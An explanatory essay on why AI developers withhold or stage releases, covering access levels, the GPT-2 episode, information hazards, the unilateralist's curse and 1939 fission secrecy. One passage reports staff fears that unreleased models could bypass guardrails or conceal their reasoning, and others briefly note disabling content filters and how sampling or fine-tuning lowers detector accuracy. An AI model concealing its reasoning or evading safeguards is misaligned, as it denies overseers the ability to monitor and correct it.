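# Withholding and Staged Release of Dangerous AI Research, and Whether the Industry Anticipates Misuse

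## What AI developers can publish or withhold

AI developers sometimes withhold a research paper, dataset or finished model, or release it in stages, because they fear that someone will use it to do harm. The practice became a public controversy in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text. Developers also released several of the strongest models of 2026 to a chosen group of users first. Google announced on 30 September that it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

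These developers worry about misuse, meaning a person's deliberate use of a technology to cause harm. A swindler who clones a young man's voice to ask his grandmother for money is misusing a speech program. Accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to detect a cyclist, are a different problem, and so are AI systems that act against their instructions. Misuse is hard to design out because so much of the technology is dual use, meaning that the same work serves beneficial and harmful ends. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a drone that delivers parcels, which may need much the same abilities as one that delivers explosives.

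### What each kind of release lets an outsider do

Developers train an AI model by running a program that processes a very large collection of text, images or other data and adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A developer can release the weights, the data, or only a description of the work. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranked the possibilities from a mere idea, through increasingly detailed papers, training data, trained models and source code, to a ready-made product. Outsiders need less skill to misuse the work when the developer shares more of it.

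At the low end of disclosure, a developer announces only that something works. Readers cannot build it from the announcement alone, but they learn that it is worth attempting. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, called this an attention hazard. For example, a fraudster who had never thought of cloning voices may now think of it, and nobody can undo that.

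A full description of a method lets a skilled team reproduce the work if it can find the data and pay for the computing. Small omissions can make this much harder. Brundage and colleagues noted that many groups publish an algorithm's code without its hyperparameters, the settings, chosen before training, that it needs to work well. But such omissions may not delay others for long, since they also reported that in 2018 other researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks.

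Source code saves another team the programming, but it does not by itself contain the trained model. Researchers can search published training data for errors, bias or private material, but a rival can also use it to train a model. According to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, developers withhold data over concerns about intellectual property, consent and privacy, and withhold training code and technical details over concerns about competition and misuse as well.

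Releasing the weights is the largest step. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without paying to train it, and can also alter it, for instance by disabling its content filters. Some people still can't afford the hardware, since a very large model will not run on an ordinary home computer. But the developer can no longer monitor or stop users, so the release of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is permanent. A developer can try to give the weights only to approved people, but researchers pass files to colleagues, and Solaiman considers this restriction unreliable as a technical barrier. Weights can also leak before their planned release, as Stable Diffusion's did in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI first offered the image generator as an online service.

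With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers. People send it requests over the internet, through a chat window or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, described this as an arm's-length interaction with a tool instead of handing the tool over. The developer can refuse requests, limit their number, keep records and close accounts.

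A developer that hosts its own model can also shut down the whole service. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company began disabling both for every customer the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July. Nobody could have disabled the models this way if their weights had already been on thousands of private machines. Even so, a hosted release is only partly reversible, because closing an account does not delete what the user has already obtained from the model. Ovadya and Whittlestone used the term "access ratchet" to describe how easy access to a technology generally cannot be reversed once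 many people have it.

### What, to whom and when

People often describe the choice as open against closed. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called that a false dichotomy, and Solaiman set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Her list is useful, but it runs two things together, since "staged" describes the timing of a release and "downloadable" its content. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, kept them apart. They put five questions to the field:

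1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. Which circumstances call for which option?
3. What process should govern the choice?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage all of this, and pay for it?

They then divided the question about options into what a developer releases, to whom, and when.

The main alternative to public release is restricted access, in which only vetted users may run a model, or may run it with fewer safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic gave cybersecurity professionals access to Mythos to strengthen their defences. It released Fable 5 to the public in June, once it was more confident in its safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported.

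*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the decision to make a component available from who can use it in practice, which depends on users' resources and on how easy the interface is. For example, someone without the necessary hardware can't use a huge file of weights. A simple chat window can let a criminal with few computer skills use a closed model.

Staged release means releasing a system in steps, by size, capability or group of users, with time between the steps to study the effects. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size. Ovadya and Whittlestone listed other ways to time a release: by a fixed date, by a new risk review every two months or so, or by an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technique. How much a developer gains by waiting depends on its head start, which is the time between when it first has a capability and when would-be attackers get it. Research on a system's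 social effects is slow by comparison, taking several weeks, often months and sometimes years, according to Solaiman.

A developer may also release nothing. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, Yeni Şafak's summary of *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The two main worries in the summary are that systems could bypass their guardrails or conceal their reasoning, not that people could misuse them. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

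### Three reasons for withholding

A developer may withhold something because it fears harmful use, wants to stay ahead of its rivals, or has a legal duty to do so, and outsiders see the same silence in each case. Self-censorship refers only to the first reason, when a researcher or laboratory chooses to withhold results because others might use them to do harm. A locksmith who discovers that a bent hairpin opens a common lock, and tells nobody in case burglars hear of it, is censoring himself. If he keeps quiet because he sells a tool that does the same job, that is trade secrecy, and if a court has forbidden him to speak, it is a legal ban.

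In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. This wording does not show how much each consideration weighed, or whether OpenAI would have published the details if only one had applied.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 14 companies on what they disclose, finds the most secrecy around training data, as its two earlier editions did. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much energy and water they used in the final training run. These figures probably wouldn't help an attacker, though they might tell a competitor something about the scale of the training.

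Safety and commercial motives can also coincide without anyone lying. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic's safety policies keep turning out to be good for its business, and that its leaders sincerely believe in them. If that is right, even a truthful answer from the company would not show an outsider which motive led to a policy.

Legal duty should be the easiest reason for withholding to recognise because an order leaves a document, though the document may not explain why the order was made. Anthropic said the directive it received in June gave no specific details of the security concern. There was also no precedent to help interpret it, since the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted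 partners. A company can legally refuse such a request, but it may have little choice in practice.

California requires large AI developers to give reasons for redacting the safety documents they must publish. Its law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), obliges them to publish a safety framework, which is generally a set of company rules that tie levels of dangerous capability, known as capability thresholds, to required safeguards. A company may redact documents it publishes under the law to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the missing text for five years, but readers cannot check the justification against that text.

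### The custom of open publication and the 2018 report

Withholding anything goes against the field's habits. Machine-learning researchers commonly publish their papers free of charge, often with the source code, so that others can check the work and build on it. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed to the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a closed-access journal, and to conferences that had begun to demand code and data. They also observed that few researchers released everything. Many papers lacked a runnable system or enough detail for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

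Brundage and colleagues had questioned the custom a year earlier. Their report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors from universities, think tanks, companies and advocacy groups. One of them was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic. The group wrote that researchers who withheld results at that time usually did so to protect intellectual property, for instance to keep others from beating them to a later finding. They asked whether security might sometimes be a reason too.

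The report proposed studying a procedure called pre-publication risk assessment, in which researchers would consider what could happen if a capability became widely available, then decide whether to publish and how much. Computer security researchers already did something similar, often publishing proof that a flaw exists without a finished tool for exploiting it. The report suggested that software that imitates a particular person's voice might call for restraint in AI publishing. It also raised the options of limiting access through hosted services or sharing only among trusted organisations that agree to inspection.

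The authors framed all this as questions. They asked whether anyone can tell in advance, with confidence, which capabilities are ripe for abuse, whether researchers would accept the assessments, and how the field would adopt them without regulation. Leaving key details out of a paper makes the work harder to reproduce for criminals and honest researchers alike. The authors did not expect limits on the spread of code to succeed fully, because some people would not comply and well-resourced attackers could turn to espionage. They warned against using concern about misuse as an excuse when the real motive is competition, and they wanted anyone who adopted new restrictions to explain the reasons publicly.

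Opinion has been divided since then. Some think developers should hold back when in doubt. Hagendorff argued that researchers regularly publish findings whose abuse anyone could have anticipated with great certainty. Releasing the work is a poor way to test such a prediction, because nobody can undo the release. Others would publish by default. They argue that openness spreads the benefits and keeps power from concentrating in a few rich companies, and that if one laboratory withholds a technique, another will probably release it. Whittlestone and Ovadya traced much of this disagreement to beliefs about how large the risks are, whether restriction works, and whether far more dangerous systems are coming soon enough to justify building procedures now.

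Some people would not rely on the companies to decide, whichever rule they follow. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes sorting users into tiers by purpose and safety, with regulators rather than developers running the tiers. Anthropic objected to the June directive but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Such a statute would have to establish who judges the evidence, since in June the company and the government disagreed about how much a single method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards mattered.

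## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI publicly tried withholding research for security reasons, a year after Brundage and colleagues had asked whether doing so might sometimes be justified. Miles Brundage and Dario Amodei helped write both the 2018 report and OpenAI's announcement.

### What GPT-2 did and what OpenAI feared

OpenAI presented GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. A user typed an opening, and the model extended it word by word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, which was more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

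*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reproduces one of OpenAI's GPT-2 samples. The prompt described scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a news story and added an evolutionary biologist, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI reported that about half the outputs were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but that the model could do badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

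OpenAI feared that people would use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and send spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the larger versions of the model, the training data and the training code, and published only a paper, the code for generating text and a small version with 124 million parameters. OpenAI called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but expected few organisations to do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the implications.

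A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that staff who tried the unfinished model had compared it to deepfakes, but for text. Some people urged the company not to release it before the US midterm elections of November 2018. The employee also described the staged release as partly symbolic, because OpenAI wanted publication habits to start changing while the stakes were low. OpenAI also wanted to frame the debate before Google did. Google researchers had just listed long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar model.

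These motives affect how to judge the result. If the staged release was mainly practice, it could succeed even if GPT-2 was harmless, but if the model was dangerous, withholding it had to prevent harm.

### Four releases in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Large sets of sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
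| August | 774 million | First version of a report on social impacts, a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, but the models are the same.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first stated that staged release was its policy in May, in an update to the announcement. OpenAI judged that the model it released in May was riskier than the smallest one but substantially less risky than the largest, and that many others could already train something similar.

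From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions with selected outsiders. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's final report on the episode, named four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Some partners received the model under a contract and some used it through a secure interface. The contract allowed only non-commercial research and required an update every four weeks. Partners had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

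By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had published a full-size version. When OpenAI released the full-size model in November, others had already published larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give other developers a complete staged release to learn from.

### How credible readers found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first experiment, a person generated many continuations of a real *New York Times* article and picked the most readable. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August, it reported that 72% of one group of readers judged such text credible, compared with 83% for genuine *Times* articles. It wrote in the same post that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language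 models.

Hand-picked stories show a model at its best, but a spammer would want text that needs no editing. Kreps and McCain therefore automated the process in October. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the three ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

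The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full version. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents. The full model produced more stories with perfect ratings, 19 against 14. One reader objected that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But Solaiman and colleagues reported that many readers who noticed errors explained them away and cited the story's general plausibility.

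This was a reasonable but narrow test. The models wrote all the stories from a single sentence on one subject, and the October experiment included no score for a genuine article as a comparison. Kreps and McCain also tested the models one after another, so news about North Korea between tests could have shifted the ratings. The experiments measured whether readers found news stories credible, which is weak evidence about phishing or impersonation and no evidence about whether a story would change anyone's vote.

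OpenAI treated the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. The larger gain, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with a model it had already released in August. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can approve several modest increases without ever considering the total increase.

### Imitating extremists and detecting the result

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie studied propaganda at Middlebury's centre on terrorism. They made four versions of GPT-2 by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of texts. The texts were manifestos by white-supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist works. They gave every version the same opening, about the greatest danger facing the world today, and collected about 50 outputs from each.

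Counting distinctive words and automatically sorting the texts by topic both clearly separated the four ideologies. The texts contained some errors. For example, the white-supremacist version produced several lines arguing that the left must destroy Christianity, apparently because one manifesto had set out arguments against Christianity to rebut them. The experiment showed that GPT-2 could pick up an ideology's vocabulary and themes. The researchers had not yet asked any readers whether the texts were convincing, and they did not measure how much effort an extremist group would save by using them.

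The Middlebury team also ran the outputs through Grover, a detector built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Its accuracy fell steeply on text from fine-tuned models, but it almost never flagged human writing. The team concluded that if Grover flagged even 1% or 2% of one network's posts, an expert could reasonably suspect that the network was using a language model. But that signal would be worth very little if Grover also flagged 1% of human posts, and the team had tested only a small sample.

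OpenAI built its own detector from an existing language model called RoBERTa. The detector was correct about 95% of the time when tested on equal numbers of passages from the full GPT-2 and from human writers, where guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy rose with passage length and passed 90% at about 70 words.

The 95% figure depends on how the would-be deceiver generates the text. GPT-2 gives every possible next word a probability, and a program then chooses one. It can choose from all the words, from only the 40 likeliest, or, in nucleus sampling, from the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%. Solaiman and colleagues trained detectors on text from one method and tested each on text from all three. For the full-size model, a detector trained on the 40-word method scored 99% on the same kind of text, 73% on nucleus sampling, and 50%, no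 better than chance, when the program could choose any word. A detector trained on nucleus sampling scored between 94% and 96% on all three.

Fine-tuning also made generated text harder to detect. In another test, OpenAI used the original GPT-2 as the detector, judging each passage by the probability the model assigned to it. The detector was right 83% to 85% of the time on text made with the 40-word method, but only 76% after OpenAI fine-tuned the writing model on Amazon reviews.

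Even a detector that was consistently 95% accurate would not be good enough for a social network. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts are machine-generated and that the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 machine-generated posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as the timing of posts or the number of accounts sharing an IP address. OpenAI published its own detector in November, while acknowledging that people could use it to practise evading detection.

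### Watching the forums

OpenAI also looked for people planning misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where users had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported that people there had discussed misusing GPT-2 and that a few had announced explicit plans. They found no clear evidence that anyone had shared malicious code, and no large-scale misuse. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and discussion of misuse had declined by May.

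The authors attributed the early interest to press coverage of the announcement. This looks like the attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone described. When OpenAI explained why it was withholding GPT-2, it also told potential misusers what the model might be good for.

Forum monitoring can miss the most skilled groups, as the authors acknowledged. They divided potential misusers into people with few skills, people able to program a tool such as a spam generator, and highly skilled groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state. People in the first two groups often talk in public, but a state intelligence service doesn't discuss its plans on a public forum. The authors thought the third group was the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting such groups. They also knew that several governments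 had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, though an experiment is not necessarily misuse.

Even if OpenAI had been able to monitor everyone, it could not have learned what would have happened if it had published everything in February, because few outsiders could have misused the full model while OpenAI withheld it. The quiet forums were evidence about the smaller versions and about public interest in language models.

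### Other researchers build their own

The first serious test of the policy was Grover, a detector that came from a larger project of the same name. In that project, researchers designed a model to write fake news so that they could study defences against it. They started in April and finished in late May. Like OpenAI, they published only the smaller versions of the writing model, but they also published the training code and sent the largest version to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, who led the project, told Shevlane that he vetted them by searching for their names on Google.

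In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of computing time, which Google gave him for free. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned the model into a myth, which made copying it more attractive.

OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, called Leahy and described possible misuse in more detail, such as Russian disinformation. Leahy took the point but still leaned towards publishing. He then heard a different argument from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. The researcher thought GPT-2 would do little direct harm, and that the more important thing was for AI developers to learn to respect one another's caution before anyone built something truly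 dangerous. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private. It had turned out much weaker than OpenAI's, so withholding it did more to set an example than to prevent harm.

On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published one. By their own measurements, it was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version. They too used free computing from Google, worth about $500,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted and that a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users specify the style of the text, such as that of a conspiracy forum.

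Other companies cooperated. Hugging Face trained a model like GPT-2 and promised not to release a bigger one before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated. Nvidia published the code for a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 but withheld the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed that decision to fear of bad publicity.

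OpenAI undermined its own policy by giving outside researchers little access. Zellers and the Brown students had both originally wanted to study GPT-2 itself, and they built their own versions when they could not get what they needed. Google had a commercial reason to help. Gokaslan believed that the company wanted to show how well its chips trained large models, and he recalled that its staff asked the students to publish quietly.

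In OpenAI's November report, Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, and motivated people could replicate the results. Three comparable models were already public by then: the Brown students' version, CTRL and the largest Grover model, which Zellers's team had released in September, according to Shevlane. The same reasoning applies to much of what OpenAI did before November, since it had published the paper and the smallest model on the first day.

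### What the nine months produced

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model for almost nine months, but anyone could download a close equivalent after about six. Shevlane called the staged release a partial success and estimated that a malicious person would have had to wait 4 to 7 months after OpenAI's announcement to download a similar model. Nobody knows when another group would have published such a model if OpenAI had said nothing, and Leahy's case suggests that the publicity made at least one replication more likely.

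OpenAI did learn from research done during the interval. In April a member of its policy team had warned a colleague that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions. By November they had measurements of how credible people found the model's text, a demonstration that it could be fine-tuned to produce propaganda, and a detector with known weaknesses. Other laboratories could reuse the contract. Most of this work only required giving a few trusted people the larger models, so it supports sharing a model with researchers before its public release, but not any particular length of delay.

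The staged release's effect on publication habits is harder to judge. An essay by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that many machine-learning researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity, while policy specialists mostly approved. The field did not agree on firm norms that year. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook each later withheld models, or parts of them, because of the risks. They did so quietly, and he could not interview the researchers involved, so OpenAI's influence on them is plausible but not established.

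No one knows whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that could be because the withholding worked or because GPT-2 was never much use to criminals.

To find out whether the delay prevented harm, someone would have had to compare misuse before and after a full model became public. Social media companies were in the best position to do this, because their account records can reveal coordinated posting even when a text detector fails. If machine-written spam and fake posts stayed rare afterward, the delay probably prevented little, but if they rose sharply, it probably postponed some harm. The dividing point would have to be August, when the Brown students published their model, rather than November, when OpenAI released its own.

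Measuring how much labour the model saved would also have helped. A researcher could have timed people writing a thousand usable phishing messages by hand, then with the smallest GPT-2, then with the largest. Solaiman and colleagues named the time and expertise needed to produce text of a given quality as key considerations in comparing models, but they reported no such trial. They did note that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing template messages from a language model without close human supervision.

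Delaying a release protects people only if someone uses the time to prepare. Solaiman and colleagues described several detectors that researchers had built during 2019, but did not report how many websites had installed one by November.

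## The case for holding back

Supporters of withholding dangerous research argue that some true information does more harm than good once it spreads, and that researchers who each decide alone will release too much of it even when they all mean well. These arguments do not depend on whether GPT-2 was dangerous. Physicists and biologists had already faced the choice of whether to withhold dangerous research, with mixed results.

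### True information that does harm

The usual term for this idea, "information hazard", comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. False information can also hurt people, for instance by persuading them that a harmful medicine is safe, but correcting it usually helps. Accuracy makes an information hazard more dangerous, since a working recipe for a poison is worse than a faulty one.

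Bostrom distinguished hazards partly by how much detail gets out. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough to create the danger, because a capable reader can work out the rest.

Even facts already in print can create an attention hazard, like the one GPT-2's publicity seems to have created. Experts who publicly discuss their worst vulnerabilities make it easier for an attacker to find a good method. Supporters of withholding can make this point when told that a result is "already out there". But hiding something can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

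Bostrom wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, and that past restrictions on information have often served special interests. He ended with two possible policies but did not choose between them. Society could stay committed to free inquiry and accept some harm, or it could decide more carefully which fields to promote and which to leave alone or impede. Under the second policy, he wanted outsiders to help make these decisions, because scholars tend to favour their own field.

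A researcher can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one, which the law professor Rebecca Crootof called the Pandora's box problem (Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*). This can make waiting worthwhile even when immediate release would do more good than harm on average. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory thinks a release has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Releasing it now is worth 4 units on average (9 minus 5). If six months of testing would reveal which case is real but use up 2 units of the benefit, the laboratory could wait and release only in the good case, for an average of 7.2 units (90% of 8).

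Waiting is better in this example only because the laboratory learns something. If it learned nothing in those six months, and nobody used them to prepare defences, it would face the same risk for a smaller benefit. The option to publish later is also worth less if someone else may publish first. And delay can do permanent harm, for example when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. Crootof thought the asymmetry favoured nondisclosure but warned that a strict rule of precaution could paralyse useful research.

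### Why the most optimistic laboratory decides

One careful laboratory cannot keep a discovery private if others have made it too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement. If the step is a mistake, a single person who overrates it is enough to cause the harm. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, and it can occur even when nobody is selfish or biased. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

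Suppose ten laboratories could each release a model that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 40%. For N laboratories that each have a chance p of making the mistake, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With twenty laboratories, it rises to 64%.

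The probability p depends on how harmful the release would be. In the model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person will mistake it for positive about 16% of the time, and at least one of four people will do so about half the time. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one of ten people will make this mistake is only about 1%. So in this model the curse matters most in doubtful cases, where reasonable people are likely to disagree.

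Laboratories therefore need a shared norm as well as individual care. To bring the combined risk for ten laboratories back to 5%, each would have to cut its own error rate to about 0.5%. Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone becomes less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The simplest first step is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning. But they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the evidence at all.

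People who cannot consult one another can use a method from auctions. The winning bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. In the same way, a laboratory about to release something that others have withheld should suspect that its own judgement is the most optimistic in the group. "The Unilateralist's Curse" calculates how much caution this requires if the true values also follow a bell curve, centred on zero. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1.

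Laboratories could also keep their own opinions but let a law, an institution or a majority vote decide, or guess how such a vote would go and follow that. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting because only one person's errors would count, though nobody is likely to accept it. Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic member could block a useful release.

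The 40% figure assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently, but they read the same papers, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a bad release would be 5%, the same as for one laboratory. For a case in between, suppose there is a 4% chance that a shared blind spot misleads all ten, and that otherwise each has about a 1% chance of erring independently. Each laboratory is still wrong about 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one bad release is now about 14%. Shared blind spots also weaken the remedy, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that all the laboratories make. Competition probably raises the risk above the model's estimate, since a company with a product to sell has an extra reason to judge it safe.

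*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* raises doubts about its own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. The paper replies that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures, and that the result of a vote depends on whether it includes the people affected or only those able to act. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the paper's concession about history as an argument against it.

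An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) raised the further objection that conformity helps already powerful groups act together. Its example was a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see fall apart. A handful of AI companies that jointly decided what the public may have would raise a similar concern, even if they meant well.

### Practising on mild cases

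Norms are hard to agree on in the week someone makes a dangerous discovery. Crootof therefore thought OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was useful whether or not the model was dangerous enough to withhold. She wanted researchers to imagine misuses of their work so regularly that the process "becomes second nature". She also listed developers who had already followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, for instance, had limited its release of a social chatbot, described how people could misuse it, and suggested ways to spot misleading chatbots made by others.

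Other supporters simply thought OpenAI had made the right decision. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), Kristian Hammond, a Northwestern University professor who also ran an AI company, called it "amazingly responsible". Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI company Fast.ai, agreed with the decision but thought OpenAI could have communicated it better. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, cited the designers of Twitter and Facebook, who he thought had not considered that they might be changing public debate in a democracy.

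In the same article, Sam Bowman of New York University said the partial release slowed researchers down without making anyone safer in the long term, and Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia said it was too early to withhold any research. If they were right, practising on mild cases has a drawback, because researchers who hear a warning about a harmless model may ignore the next one. The events of 2019 do not settle this. Several developers copied OpenAI when they had little to lose by holding back, which is weak evidence of what they would do with a valuable product.

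### Physicists and fission, 1939 to 1940

Nuclear physicists had no such habit in January 1939, when they learned that a uranium nucleus can split after a neutron hits it, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about nuclear weapons for years. If each fission released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep the work secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

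By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases about two neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wishes and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. A rival team in Washington agreed, two leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep the important results from military experts.

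Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the agreement. Joliot believed in open science, and his team had already published that fission releases neutrons. They doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also feared that rivals would overtake them, making it harder to raise money for work on nuclear power. An American news release had wrongly credited their discovery to the Washington team, so the secret already seemed to be out. The official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined.

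In April, Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and the Columbia group gave up and published as well. The French paper led scientists in Britain and Germany, and possibly the Soviet Union, to alert their governments. One refusal ended the agreement, as in the unilateralist's curse, although Joliot's team also had its own interests to protect.

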